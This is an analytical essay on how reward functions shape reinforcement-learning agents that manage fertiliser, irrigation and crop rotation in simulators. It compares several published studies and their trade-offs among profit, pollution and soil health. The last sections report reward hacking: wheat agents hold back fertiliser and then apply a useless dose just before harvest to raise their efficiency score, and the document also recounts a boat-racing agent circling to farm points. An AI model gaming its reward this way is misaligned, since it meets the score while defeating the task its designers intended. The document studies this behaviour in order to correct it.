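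Spreading fertiliser also takes machines and labour. In the CyclesGym experiments, Turchetta and colleagues rewarded an agent for the crop's value minus the cost of nitrogen, and it learned to fertilise more often than most farmers would. With a fixed charge of $50 per hectare for each application, it fertilised less often.

### Why profit barely restrains the dose

Scoring on profit instead of yield lowers the dose by 35 kg but raises profit by only €17 per hectare, or about 1%. Every dose between 183 and 248 kg earns within 1% of the maximum profit. Economists call this a flat payoff function, and it is common in farming. *Flat Earth Economics* (Pannell, 2006) argues that even large deviations from the best decision often make little difference to the payoff. For wheat, *Thinking like an economist 24* (Pannell Discussions, 2006) reports that field measurements and simple calculations usually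 show a wide range of nitrogen doses with almost the same profit.

The best dose is hard to learn because profit changes little near it. If weather changes the yield by about a tonne from season to season, it changes income by about €180, about ten times the €17 difference in profit between the yield-maximising and profit-maximising doses. An agent would need roughly 900 seasons with each dose to detect that difference reliably, unless it could compare the doses in identical weather.

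Flat payoffs also make pollution cheap to reduce. Cutting the dose from 250 to 180 kg costs the farmer less than €1 per hectare and lowers the surplus from 70 to 7 kg. Cutting it from 215 to 180 kg costs €18. Pannell counts the freedom to pursue aims that the payoff calculation omits among the main consequences of flat payoffs for decision makers. Scoring an agent on profit alone does not reward it for using that freedom to reduce pollution.

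The CyclesGym agents used substantially more nitrogen than standard plans for Pennsylvania maize and earned more in the simulator, about 10% more in one-year runs and almost 30% more in five-year runs. Turchetta and colleagues think this is probably because the experts behind the standard plans also considered factors such as environmental norms, which the agents had no information about. If so, part of the agents' advantage came from ignoring a real objective. But the five-year gap is surprisingly large if profit changes as little near the optimal nitrogen rate as field trials usually find, so the simulator may also exaggerate the benefit of extra nitrogen.

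### Putting a price on leaching and nitrous oxide

The obvious repair is to subtract the cost of pollution from the reward. If each kilogram of nitrogen applied does $d$ euros of damage, the best dose on the example curve is

$$N^* \approx 250 - 34.7\,(1 + d),$$

so every additional euro of damage lowers it by about 35 kg. The difficulty is deciding whose estimate of $d$ to use. A farmer pays nothing for nitrate that leaves the field, while a water company downstream may pay a lot to remove it, and a climate regulator would add a charge for nitrous oxide.

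Published scores differ widely even on the simpler question of how much grain a kilogram of nitrogen should be worth. *Towards an efficient and risk aware strategy for guiding farmers* (Gautron, Baudry and colleagues, 2022) uses 15 kg because that is the average return farmers across sub-Saharan Africa get from nitrogen. Its score, Yield Excess, is the yield gained from fertiliser minus 15 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen applied. On the example curve, it would lead to a dose of 156 kg, compared with 238 kg at a price of 2 kg of grain.

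It also matters which nitrogen the agent is charged for. Teagasc reports that the nitrate left in the soil at harvest stays fairly stable until the dose exceeds the economic optimum, and then rises steadily. A charge on every kilogram applied therefore penalises nitrogen that the crop would have taken up. At a damage charge of €2 per kilogram, the best dose in the example is 146 kg, and the grain removes about 18 kg more nitrogen than the fertiliser supplies, so the agent reduces pollution by depleting the soil's nitrogen. A charge on the surplus avoids this, because no charge, however high, would push the best dose below 171 kg, where the surplus reaches zero. At €1 per kilogram of surplus, the best dose is 187 kg.

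Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Agricultural Fertilization and Irrigation*, tested prices for both leaching and nitrous oxide. Their agent fertilises and irrigates simulated maize at a research station in Michigan, choosing each day among 25 combinations of nitrogen and water. Its reward is

$$R_t = 0.2\,Y - 2N_t - 2I_t - 30L_t - 100\,O_t,$$

where $N_t$ is the day's nitrogen, $I_t$ the irrigation in millimetres, $L_t$ the nitrate leached and $O_t$ the nitrous oxide emitted. The yield $Y$ counts only on the day of harvest. Everything except water is in kilograms per hectare. A kilogram of leached nitrate therefore costs as much as 150 kg of grain, and a kilogram of nitrous oxide as much as 500 kg.

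The weights on yield, nitrogen and water match those in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. Wang and colleagues chose the other two weights by trying several values on the 2012 season and keeping those that gave a high reward while maintaining output, not by estimating harm. A weight chosen this way is unlikely to reduce the farm's yield much, even if the true damage would justify a large loss of yield.

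They trained one agent with a penalty on leaching, one with a penalty on nitrous oxide and one with both:

| Result for 2012 | Leaching only | Nitrous oxide only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (kg/ha) | 11,190 | 10,549 | 11,305 |
| Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | 140 | 140 | 180 |
| Irrigation (mm) | 310 | 270 | 300 |
| Nitrate leached (kg/ha) | 0.0009 | 0.21 | 0.175 |
| Nitrous oxide (kg/ha) | 0.314 | 0.223 | 0.251 |
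| Reward used in training | 1,338 | 1,267 | 1,272 |

Compared with the first agent, the second emitted 29% less nitrous oxide and harvested 6% less grain, while the third emitted 20% less and harvested slightly more. The third agent's results may not be good evidence for including both penalties. Under the full reward formula, which includes both, the first agent's results would score about 1,307, higher than the third agent's 1,272, even though only the third agent had trained on that formula. So the third agent hadn't found the best policy for its own reward, and some of the differences in the table may be due to chance in training. Wang and colleagues list a single random seed and tested each agent on a single season.

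The pollution terms are also very small compared with the rest of the reward. The third agent's grain adds 2,261 points, and its nitrous oxide subtracts 25. The effect appeared when Wang and colleagues trained new agents for climates up to 3°C warmer. In those climates, the policy learned for 2012 used on average 149% more nitrogen and 341% more water than the new policies. The new policies leached much less nitrate but emitted about 0.1 kg more nitrous oxide per hectare, contrary to the researchers' expectations. At a weight of 100, the extra emissions subtract only 10 points, which an agent can recover by using 5 kg less nitrogen.

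The simulator also does not calculate the emissions being priced. Wang and colleagues estimated them with neural networks trained on 919 measurements from fields that had all received 170 kg of nitrogen per hectare. For any other dose $x$, they multiplied the estimate by $e^{0.0073(x-170)}$, a relationship fitted to other maize fields. Under this formula, cutting the dose from 170 to 100 kg lowers estimated emissions by 40%, but the station's own data cannot confirm that because they cover only one dose.

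Turchetta and colleagues consider it more principled to represent environmental rules as limits than as negative rewards. CyclesGym lets users limit total fertiliser, leaching and gaseous losses, but the researchers left experiments with these limits to future work.

### Water from a shared source

Wang and colleagues' reward deducts the equivalent of 10 kg of grain for each millimetre of irrigation, in both wet and dry years. When they cut rainfall by 80%, the newly trained agent used 300% more irrigation to keep its yield up, and harvested 120% more than the policy learned for 2012. That response is sensible for a farm with its own reliable water supply, but if the water comes from a shared aquifer, the agent pumps more just when neighbouring farms also need more.

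A simulator of one field doesn't model the aquifer, so pumping now never makes water scarcer later. The designer could raise the price of water as the water table falls, or give the agent a seasonal allowance. Either would require a forecast of what the other farms will do. That forecast becomes harder if many farms install the same agent, because they would all respond to a drought by pumping more at the same time.

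### The soil after the last harvest

An agent trained on single seasons can use up the soil's reserves without penalty, because its reward stops at harvest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward contains no measure of soil health, so their agents don't directly optimize for it.

CyclesGym shows that planning for the short term can reduce profit. Turchetta and colleagues trained agents on one-, two- or five-year episodes, then compared their profits over each period. The table gives average profit in thousands of dollars per hectare per year.

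| Policy | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the full period | 2.05 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Trained for one year | 2.05 | 1.93 | 1.74 |
| Standard Pennsylvania advice | 1.86 | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| No nitrogen | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Over five years, the agent trained on single years earned 14% less than the one trained for the full period. Nitrogen already in the soil at the start may explain the gap. Without fertiliser (last row), maize earns almost twice as much in the first year as it averages over five, probably because it uses up that nitrogen. An agent trained on one-year episodes starts each episode with the nitrogen in place, so it never has to grow a crop in the soil left by its previous one.

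Longer episodes can make an agent look after the soil even if the reward is only profit. In another CyclesGym experiment, the agent chose between maize and soybean each spring and could not fertilise. It learned to grow mostly soybean, which adds nitrogen to the soil, with an occasional year of maize. In training this earned $1,350 per hectare per year, compared with $1,300 for soybean every year. But the policy did not transfer well to a second site, where over a longer period it averaged $1,130, less than the $1,190 from a fixed rotation of two years of soybean and one of maize. The agent in the rotation task in *AgriManager* (2026) is also scored on its total over many years, but that total is gross revenue, which leaves out costs.

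A longer episode still has a last year, in which the agent has the same incentive to run down the soil. The discount factor can also cancel the benefit. Wang and colleagues use a factor of 0.99 per day, so a reward one year away counts for

$$0.99^{365} \approx 0.026$$

of its full value. With this factor, an agent would almost ignore next year's harvest even if its episodes lasted for decades.

Another repair is to give the soil a terminal value, a payment at the end of the episode for the condition in which the agent leaves the field:

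$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t + p_N S_T + p_C C_T\right].$$

Here $S_T$ is the nitrogen held in the soil's organic matter at the end, $C_T$ is the soil carbon, and $p_N$ and $p_C$ are their prices. A reasonable starting point for $p_N$ is the price of the fertiliser that the soil nitrogen would replace. If $p_N$ is too low, the agent depletes the soil's nitrogen. If it is too high, the agent may buy fertiliser just to store it in the soil. At €1.20 per kilogram, the agent would earn 20 cents on every kilogram it bought for €1 and managed to store. Nitrate must be left out of the calculation because winter rain can wash it away after harvest, so paying for it would reward pollution. Carbon is even harder to price because its benefits build up over decades and fertiliser can't replace them.

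A designer can avoid valuing the soil directly by rewarding practices that are supposed to protect it. Wang and Knowling did this for a farm in South Australia in *More Profits in Good Years, Less Risk in Bad* (2025). Their agent chooses canola, lentil or wheat each year, using results from the crop model APSIM. Its reward includes the gross margin (income minus variable costs), clipped to a fixed range. The agent also receives a bonus that rises with soil water, a small penalty for repeating a crop too often, and a small bonus if the last three years include different crops.

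The rotation terms are proxies too, since an agent can earn the diversity bonus by alternating crops that all deplete the soil. Both policies that Wang and Knowling compared included these terms and differed only in the bonus for stored water, so they didn't test whether the rotation terms help. The average return was 10.7% higher with the water bonus, but they don't state whether the return includes that bonus. If it does, the agent with the bonus could score higher without farming better. In a more convincing check, they replayed both policies over the years 1990 to 2022 and added up the gross margin alone. The policy trained with the water bonus finished modestly ahead.

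### Bad years behind a good average

Clipping the gross margin keeps a few extreme years from dominating training, but it can also hide the years a farmer fears most. If the lower bound were a loss of A$200 per hectare, a loss of A$900 would get the same score. Averaging the margin over many years also hides severe losses, though to a lesser extent.

Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, show how much an average can hide. They used DSSAT to simulate a million maize harvests for each of four planting dates, on shallow sandy soil without irrigation. The two best dates were days 87 and 102:

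| Yield (kg/ha) | Day 87 | Day 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all seasons | 3,629 | 3,586 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 1,059 | 1,515 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 287 | 538 |

An agent that maximises average yield would plant on day 87. Waiting until day 102 lowers the yield by 43 kg in an average season but raises it by 456 kg in the worst fifth of seasons, when a family that lives on its own maize could need the extra grain to have enough to eat.

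The average of the worst seasons is known as the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a yield $X$ and a fraction $\alpha$,

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le q_{\alpha}\right],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the yield that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of seasons from the rest. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and smaller values give more weight to bad years.

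Gautron, Baudry and colleagues used Yield Excess to choose among ten fertiliser plans in a simulated trial with 500 maize farmers in southern Mali. They scored each plan by its average Yield Excess in the worst 30% of seasons. By this measure, a plan with 70 kg of nitrogen was best on five of seven soil types, and the heaviest plan, with 180 kg, was best on none. To protect farmers during the trial, the researchers used an algorithm that gradually moved volunteers to plans that had done well in bad seasons. After four years, the worst 30% of results averaged 318 kg per hectare, compared with 74 kg in a conventional trial that gave every plan an equal share for five years.

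Risk-sensitive scores seem more promising for choosing planting dates and crops than for setting fertiliser doses. Pannell Discussions' *Risk aversion and fertiliser decisions* reports that realistic levels of risk aversion changed the best fertiliser dose by less than 1 kg per hectare. Such scores also need a lot of data, since the worst fifth of 39 recorded seasons is only about eight. Simulated bad years may also be too mild. The Mali simulations, for example, included shortages of water and nitrogen but no pests, diseases or weeds.

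Protection against bad years may also reduce average profit. *Robust Crop Planning under Uncertainty* (2025) plans crops over seven years, with a penalty for rotations that strain the soil. One cautious version reduced total profit by 11.0%, while another, which added edible fungi and crops that complement each other, came within 2.4% of the most profitable plan. This difference is visible because the paper reports total profit, worst-case profit and year-to-year volatility separately instead of combining them into one score.

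### A set of policies in place of fixed weights

Multi-objective reinforcement learning treats yield, leaching and the other quantities as separate objectives. Some methods still combine them into one score and train one policy. Others, as *TREX* (2026) explains, learn a set of policies with different trade-offs, so the user can choose among them later. The goal of these methods is to find the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without making another worse.

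On the example nitrogen curve, if the objectives are high profit and low surplus, doses from 171 to 215 kg are on the Pareto front. A dose of 250 kg is not, because 215 kg gives more profit and less surplus. Moving from 215 to 180 kg lowers profit by €18 per hectare and surplus by 30 kg. A farmer and a water authority could discuss that exchange without first agreeing on a price for nitrate.

The number of possible trade-offs grows quickly with the number of objectives. With five objectives and weights in steps of 10%, there are 1,001 combinations of weights. Wang and colleagues, who name multi-objective learning as their next step, needed about 22 hours to train each agent. At that rate, training one agent for each combination would take about two and a half years on a single machine.

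One way to reduce the work is to train a single policy that receives the weights as an input. *BoreaRL* (2025) tries this in a simulator of northern forests, where the objectives are to store carbon and to limit the thawing of frozen ground. The weights change between training episodes, so the policy can learn to adjust to different preferences without retraining. However, agents trained only to store carbon improved quickly, while those trained only to limit thaw barely improved. On a farm, a similar failure could make low leaching look far more expensive than it is, and the farmer would not know that the agent had failed to learn how to achieve it.

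Somebody also has to choose a policy from the set. If the farmer chooses alone, the €18 comes out of the farm's income and most of the benefit goes to people downstream.

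## Four reward functions tried on the same wheat field

Rewards are hard to compare across studies because the crop, soil and simulator usually change too. Baja and colleagues kept these fixed. They trained four agents on their simulated wheat field at Lelystad, with the same algorithm and the same kind of random weather but a different reward for each. Three of the rewards come from earlier studies. The fourth is their own and scores nitrogen use efficiency (NUE) and nitrogen surplus directly.

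The agent with the new reward trained ten times from different random starting points, and the other three trained under similar conditions. All four were meant to fertilise only a few times, between emergence and flowering. The test used recorded weather from 1983 to 2021, and the published results are medians over those 39 seasons and the training runs.

### The rewards and where they come from

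In the formulas below, $Y$ is the grain yield, $N$ the nitrogen applied and $L$ the nitrogen leached, all in kilograms per hectare over the season.

The relative-yield agent has the reward that Overweg and colleagues introduced with CropGym. Each week it earns the growth in grain, minus the growth of an unfertilised crop in the same weather, minus a penalty for fertiliser. Over a season this adds up to

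$$R = Y - Y_0 - 10N,$$

where $Y_0$ is the yield of the unfertilised crop. The agent can't change $Y_0$, so subtracting it has no effect on which policy is best. It only removes some of the luck of the weather from the score. The number that shapes the policy is the 10, which makes a kilogram of nitrogen cost as much as 10 kg of grain. Overweg and colleagues set it well above the market price in order to discourage fertiliser use.

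The leaching agent has the reward

$$R = 0.2Y - N - 5L.$$

The reward falls by the equivalent of 5 kg of grain for each kilogram of nitrogen applied, and by another 25 kg if that kilogram leaches. The weights come from *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, which tried five sets of weights on maize. An earlier version of the formula, in *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*, gave yield, nitrogen and leaching the same weight of 0.1 and added a penalty if total nitrogen passed a threshold. It counted the whole plant above the ground as yield, including stalks and leaves that a grain farmer doesn't sell. On that study's Iowa field, about 0.1 kg of nitrate leached whatever the dose, so the leaching term took only about a hundredth of a point off a score of more than 2,000.

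The profit agent earns the value of the grain minus the cost of the fertiliser, as in Turchetta and colleagues' CyclesGym experiments:

$$R = 0.18167\,Y - p_N N.$$

The first number is the 2020 Dutch wheat price in euros per kilogram, and $p_N$ is the price of nitrogen. The value of $p_N$ used in training is less clear than it should be.

The efficiency agent earns nothing until harvest, apart from the training bonus for unfamiliar conditions. Its reward is

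$$R = \phi_{\text{NUE}}\,\phi_{S} + Y_{\text{cond}},$$

with

$$\phi_{\text{NUE}} = \text{clip}\big(1 - (|\text{NUE} - 0.7| - 0.2)\big), \qquad \phi_S = \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{|S - 20| - 20}{100}\right).$$

$S$ is the surplus, and "clip" keeps a result between 0 and 1. The first factor equals 1 when NUE is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the second equals 1 when the surplus is between 0 and 40 kg. Both fall gradually outside those ranges. The yield term $Y_{\text{cond}}$ is zero unless both factors equal 1. Inside the ranges, it rises from 0 for an unfertilised crop on poor soil to about 1 for a crop yielding its average potential.

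This makes the score jump at the edge of the range. A season with a surplus of 52.6 kg and an acceptable NUE scores 0.87, however much grain it produces. If the surplus falls below 40 kg and the harvest is good, the score is about 2.

Baja and colleagues compare the agents with two baselines. The first, standard practice, is a schedule from Dutch field experiments that applies 220 kg of nitrogen in three doses on fixed dates. The second, Demeter, is a plan that an optimiser makes for each season to maximise the efficiency reward, knowing all of the season's weather in advance. It shows roughly how high that reward can go, but no farmer could follow it.

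### What the agents did

| Policy | Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | NUE | Nitrogen loss (kg/ha) | Surplus minus loss (kg/ha) | Profit (€/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-yield agent | 210 | 9.61 | 50 | 0.79 | 48 | 2 | 1,460 |
| Leaching agent | 140 | 9.05 | −11 | 1.07 | 35 | −46 | 1,390 |
| Profit agent | 290 | 9.93 | 120 | 0.61 | 46 | 74 | 1,490 |
| Efficiency agent | 190 | 9.43 | 27 | 0.87 | 43 | −15 | 1,440 |
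| Standard practice | 220 | 9.61 | 53 | 0.78 | 45 | 8 | 1,490 |
| Demeter | 202 | 9.73 | 40 | 0.83 | 38 | 2 | 1,490 |

Nitrogen loss is the nitrogen that leaches or escapes as gas before harvest. Subtracting it from the surplus estimates how much nitrogen the field gains or loses over the season if the straw stays on it. That column is approximate because it is calculated from the published medians.

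### More nitrogen for the same profit

The profit agent applied 70 kg more nitrogen than standard practice and more than doubled the surplus, but its median profit was the same. The extra nitrogen added about 320 kg of grain, or 4.6 kg per kilogram of nitrogen. Whether the extra nitrogen pays for itself depends on its price.

Baja and colleagues give a price of €20.49 per 100 kg of "N fertilizer", which could mean pure nitrogen or the fertilizer product as sold. Dutch market reports suggest the latter. *Fertilizer prices in calmer waters* (Bakker, 2020) lists 100 kg of calcium ammonium nitrate, which is 27% nitrogen, at €17.20 in late August 2020, and the brand Nutramon at €19.90. An undated Boerenbusiness report, apparently from April of the same year, gives €22.55 for the 27% product. The €20.49 price falls in the middle of this range. If it refers to a 27% product, a kilogram of nitrogen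 cost about €0.76, the price of 4.2 kg of grain. If it refers to pure nitrogen, a kilogram cost €0.20, the price of 1.1 kg of grain, which is far below any market price for nitrogen.

The reward formula multiplies the price by the kilograms of nitrogen applied, so the agent may have trained with nitrogen at about a quarter of its real cost. If it did, the heavy dose was the right choice under its reward, because the extra 70 kg added €58 of grain and cost €14. At the realistic price, the extra nitrogen would cost €53, leaving a gain of only €5 per hectare. The rewards for 220 kg and 290 kg would then be nearly equal, and chance in training could determine which dose the agent settled on.

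The published profits fit the realistic price better because they show a tie, but neither price reproduces them. The published figures are €89 to €148 below what the median yields and doses imply at the realistic price, and €211 to €255 below at the literal price. The calculation probably includes some cost that the article doesn't mention.

Related studies have the same ambiguity. Overweg and colleagues write that a fertiliser penalty of about 1 would match a Dutch farmer's costs, because wheat and fertiliser have similar prices. That is plausible for a kilogram of fertiliser product, as is the penalty of 2 in *To Measure or Not*. But the agents choose doses in kilograms of nitrogen, and the 2020 figure for a kilogram of nitrogen would be about 4.

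Whichever price the agent trained on, its reward had no term favouring the smaller of two equally profitable doses. *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* reports an extreme case of this, from a test on Florida maize with the price of nitrogen set to zero. The agent applied 19,920 kg per hectare, about a hundred times as much as an agent that paid the market price. It harvested 13 kg more grain, and more than 6 tonnes of nitrate leached.

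A reward with fixed prices also goes out of date. At the prices AHDB reported for the end of March 2026, the profit agent's extra 70 kg would cost £106 and add £58 worth of grain. The policy that tied with standard practice in 2020 would earn about £48 per hectare less.

Despite the large surplus, the profit agent's simulated nitrogen pollution was only about 1 kg higher than under standard practice, which Baja and colleagues attribute partly to nitrogen that ends up in leaves and stems instead of grain. But the simulation stops at harvest, when the soil and straw hold roughly 74 kg more nitrogen than at the start under the profit agent, compared with 8 kg more under standard practice. Some of that nitrogen would feed the next crop and some would leach over the winter. A simulation of one season can't show how much would go each way, so its loss figure probably understates the policy's pollution.

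### Less leaching, at the soil's expense

The leaching agent had the opposite problem. It applied 140 kg of nitrogen, and seed and deposition from the air brought the total to about 160 kg, but the grain removed about 170 kg. After nitrogen losses, the field ended the season with about 46 kg less nitrogen than it started with. Compared with standard practice, the agent reduced nitrogen loss by 10 kg per hectare, but it also produced 0.56 tonnes less grain and earned €100 less profit.

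The reward encourages this because it penalises fertiliser use and leaching but not the removal of nitrogen from the soil. The agent can also do little to reduce leaching except apply less fertiliser. Each test season begins with 70 kg of nitrate in the soil, and Baja and colleagues note that much of the nitrogen present at sowing leaches early in the season. Changing the spring dose can't recover that nitrogen. Cutting the dose by 80 kg reduced losses by only 10 kg.

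In Florida, the same weights for yield, nitrogen and leaching had almost no effect. An agent trained on profit alone and one also penalized for leaching both applied 200 kg of nitrogen to their maize. The penalized agent leached slightly more, 39 kg compared with 36. A designer who had tested the formula only in Florida would have had no warning that it could lead to soil mining in the Netherlands. Designers have to check the weights again for each field, using a measure that the formula leaves out, such as the surplus.

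### A narrow target for the efficiency agent

The efficiency agent roughly halved the nitrogen surplus, from 53 kg under standard practice to 27 kg. In a direct comparison, Baja and colleagues found that it harvested 0.15 tonnes less grain per hectare than standard practice and earned about €10 less, with an interval from €60 less to €30 more. This small difference in earnings is consistent with economists' finding that profit changes little across a range of nitrogen rates. The agent also reduced actual nitrogen loss by only about 4 kg, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

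This agent's NUE was also above 0.9 in 10 of the 39 test years, a level the EU Nitrogen Expert Panel treats as a risk of soil mining. The policies it was supposed to improve on, standard practice and the relative-yield agent, stayed within the range for NUE every year.

At a supply of about 210 kg, an NUE of at most 0.9 means that at least 21 kg of nitrogen must stay out of the grain, which narrows the allowed surplus from 0–40 kg to 21–40 kg. The agent's median surplus of 27 kg is only 6 kg above that minimum, and its doses come in steps of 10 kg. A season in which the grain takes up slightly more nitrogen than usual is enough to push the surplus below 21 kg.

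Demeter can aim better because it knows the season's weather in advance. Its median surplus is 39.9 kg, just below the 40 kg limit, because more nitrogen means more grain and the reward doesn't penalise a surplus of that size. An agent that could predict the weather well would also aim for the limit. A designer who never wants a surplus above 40 kg would need to set the reward's limit lower than that.

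The choice of 40 kg also affects the ranking. Under the EU panel's wider limit of 80 kg, standard practice would be inside both ranges in a typical year and would score about 2, almost as much as Demeter. The efficiency agent would still miss the NUE range in ten of the years. This comparison is unfair to the agent, which would have learned to apply more nitrogen if it had trained with the wider limit. But it shows that much of the agent's advantage comes from the limit its designers chose.

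The lower limit may even be too strict for the soil. The efficiency agent's surplus of 27 kg was officially in the desirable range, but its field lost 43 kg to water and air, so it ended the season about 15 kg poorer. Standard practice came out about 8 kg ahead. If a farmer repeated the efficiency agent's policy every year, less nitrate would probably remain each autumn and the losses would shrink, so the reserves might not keep falling at that rate. Simulating several consecutive seasons would show where they settle.

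Choices like this matter more if a government relies on the results. Hilmy Baja, who led the study, told Food Ingredients First that policymakers could give CropGym a goal such as optimal NUE and use the practices it finds to explore possible rules. A rule based on the 40 kg limit would require farmers to cut nitrogen by about 30 kg per hectare, while one based on the 80 kg limit might require no change from farmers who already followed the standard schedule.

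Many real farms don't do as well as that schedule. Baja and colleagues cite a survey of Dutch farms in which winter wheat had an NUE of about 0.8 and a surplus of about 78 kg. They say this matches their standard practice. The NUE does match, but the simulated surplus is 25 kg lower. The efficiency agent might therefore be a bigger improvement over an ordinary farm than over this baseline, provided the simulator models the soil correctly.

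### How much is due to the reward and how much to training

Baja and colleagues rank the policies by the efficiency reward, which only one of the four agents was trained on, so that agent's first place is unsurprising. The table gives a fairer test by scoring every policy on every reward, using the published medians. The first two columns are in kilograms of grain and leave out constant terms. They use total nitrogen loss in place of leaching because the article doesn't report leaching separately.

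| Policy | Relative-yield reward | Leaching reward | Profit (€/ha) | Efficiency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-yield agent | 7,510 | 7,363 | 1,460 | 0.85 |
| Leaching agent | 7,650 | 7,480 | 1,390 | 0.56 |
| Profit agent | 7,030 | 7,323 | 1,490 | 0.19 |
| Efficiency agent | 7,530 | 7,415 | 1,440 | 0.99 |
| Standard practice | 7,410 | 7,385 | 1,490 | 0.86 |
| Demeter | 7,707 | 7,779 | 1,490 | 2.05 |

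Demeter comes first or ties for first in every column, although it was optimised only for the efficiency reward. With perfect knowledge of the weather, one plan can score well on all four rewards without a large surplus or soil mining. Some of the damage in the results must therefore come from agents that didn't find the best policy for their own reward. It is hard to say how much, because no real agent has Demeter's information.

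The relative-yield agent scored lower on its own reward than the leaching agent did. Raising nitrogen from 140 to 210 kg added 8 kg of grain per extra kilogram of nitrogen, less than the 10 kg that the reward subtracts. The agent seems to have applied more nitrogen than was good for its score, which kept it well away from soil mining. If so, its perfect record on NUE is partly due to incomplete training, and a better-trained version might have done worse for the soil. However, the scores differ by only about 2%, which is less than the uncertainty in the median yields.

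The relative-yield and leaching rewards also penalize nitrogen more similarly than their formulas suggest. The relative-yield reward deducts 10 kg of grain for each kilogram of nitrogen applied. The leaching reward deducts 5 kg for each kilogram applied, plus 25 kg for each kilogram lost. About 19% of the additional nitrogen between the two agents' doses was lost, which adds nearly 5 kg per kilogram applied and brings the total close to 10 kg. Despite these similar penalties, one agent applied 210 kg of nitrogen and the other 140 kg.

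Timing may explain the gap. The relative-yield agent receives credit for grain as it grows, while the leaching agent is penalised immediately for each dose and gets no credit for grain until harvest. Both methods add up to a similar total, but an agent that is still learning will encounter the penalties first and may settle on too little fertiliser. Something similar happened in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, whose reward has the same timing. When its agents could observe only what a farmer can easily measure, they all ended up applying no nitrogen or water.

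The efficiency agent also fell short on its own reward. Its median score was 0.99, just below 1, so at least half of its results missed one of the two ranges, even though its median NUE and median surplus are both within them. The count of 10 years in 39 appears to come from its best training run, and a typical run probably did worse.

Two other differences complicate the comparison. Baja and colleagues used constraints to try to keep the relative-yield, leaching and profit agents within the NUE and surplus ranges, but the efficiency agent had no such constraints. The network meant to predict violations failed to do so, and the printed formulas penalize an agent for being inside the ranges instead of outside, which may be only a misprint. The large surplus and the soil mining therefore occurred despite an attempt to prevent them, and a faulty constraint could also have disturbed the training.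 Also, the agents trained on soils that began with an average of 35 kg of mineral nitrogen, half as much as the test field. The standard schedule comes from experiments on that field, and Baja and colleagues describe it as the best fixed dose for the field's starting nitrogen, so it had an advantage over all four agents.

The profit agent produced a nitrogen surplus because its reward ignores surplus nitrogen, and the leaching agent mined the soil because its reward ignores the soil's reserves. The size of each effect is less certain, because the training algorithm may also have influenced it. Baja and colleagues ran their optimiser only on the efficiency reward. Running it on the other three, with nitrogen at its real price, would show how much nitrogen each reward favours independently of the training algorithm.

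## Loopholes in the rules, and constraints that close them

Baja and colleagues allowed their agents to fertilise only between emergence and flowering. They added this rule because earlier versions held back fertiliser until the end of the season and then spread it just before harvest, when the wheat had almost no use for it. The researchers call this reward hacking and describe it as unrealistic and potentially harmful.

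They explain the waiting as a way to keep nitrogen input low, which raises NUE. That doesn't explain the late dose, because the published reward counts every kilogram applied before harvest, so a late dose lowers NUE again. The agent probably adds it because the reward favours a range of NUE, and an unfertilised crop ends up far above that range. The table below gives the published reward for four plans. The nitrogen figures are invented, and seed and air supply 20 kg of nitrogen in each plan.

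| Plan | Supply (kg/ha) | In grain (kg/ha) | NUE | Surplus (kg/ha) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fertiliser | 20 | 90 | 4.5 | −70 | 0 |
| 100 kg just before harvest | 120 | 90 | 0.75 | 30 | about 1 |
| 140 kg in spring | 160 | 170 | 1.06 | −10 | 0.75 |
| 140 kg in spring, 40 kg just before harvest | 200 | 170 | 0.85 | 30 | nearly 2 |

In spring, a dose changes both the nitrogen supplied and the nitrogen the grain will contain, and the second effect depends on months of weather. Just before harvest, the grain's nitrogen is almost fixed and is one of the twenty numbers the agent observes, so the agent can choose a dose that puts both NUE and surplus in range. A farm that grew an unfertilised crop and spread 100 kg on it at the end would score higher than standard practice, which had a median score of 0.86. The last plan in the table scores nearly as high as Demeter, the plan made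 with knowledge of the season's weather.

On a real field, the late nitrogen would still be in the soil when the autumn rain came, with no crop to take it up. The simulated loss figure stops at harvest, so it would leave out most of the damage.

### Free trips across the field

The simulator also omits the cost of driving a fertiliser spreader across the field. Nitrate left in the soil can leach, so the best plan in a simulator is often to give the crop a little nitrogen at a time, as it needs it. Baja and colleagues accept that small daily doses would improve uptake, but rule them out as impractical because every application has fixed labour and machinery costs.

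At CyclesGym's charge of $50 per hectare for each application, fifteen small doses would cost $600 per hectare more than three large ones. The whole wheat crop at Lelystad earned about €1,490 per hectare. A score that omits the application charge could therefore favour a plan that loses much of the farm's profit.

### Flawed rewards and loosely specified environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, and distinguishes agents that game a reward from agents that break the intended limits of their environment. An agent that applies the late dose is gaming its reward, because the formula counts useless nitrogen as part of a balanced supply. The frequent small doses are closer to a failure of the environment, because even a sensible measure of profit will favour them if the simulator charges nothing for labour.

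The distinction isn't always clear. In one account, an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Rewarding the targets would have done much less harm if they had not reappeared. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a designer can't judge a reward without also examining the environment.

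The same applies to the late dose, which raises the score only if the formula credits it and the simulator allows fertiliser on ripe wheat. A designer could block the dose or change the reward to subtract the nitrate left in the soil at harvest.

Published examples from farm and greenhouse simulators are scarce, and the late dose is the clearest. The Florida agent with free nitrogen nearly qualifies, but its designers made nitrogen free deliberately. The shortage of examples is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because researchers usually share these stories informally and seldom document them, as Dharna and colleagues observe. Even the wheat case appears only in a brief remark about why the final agents had constraints.

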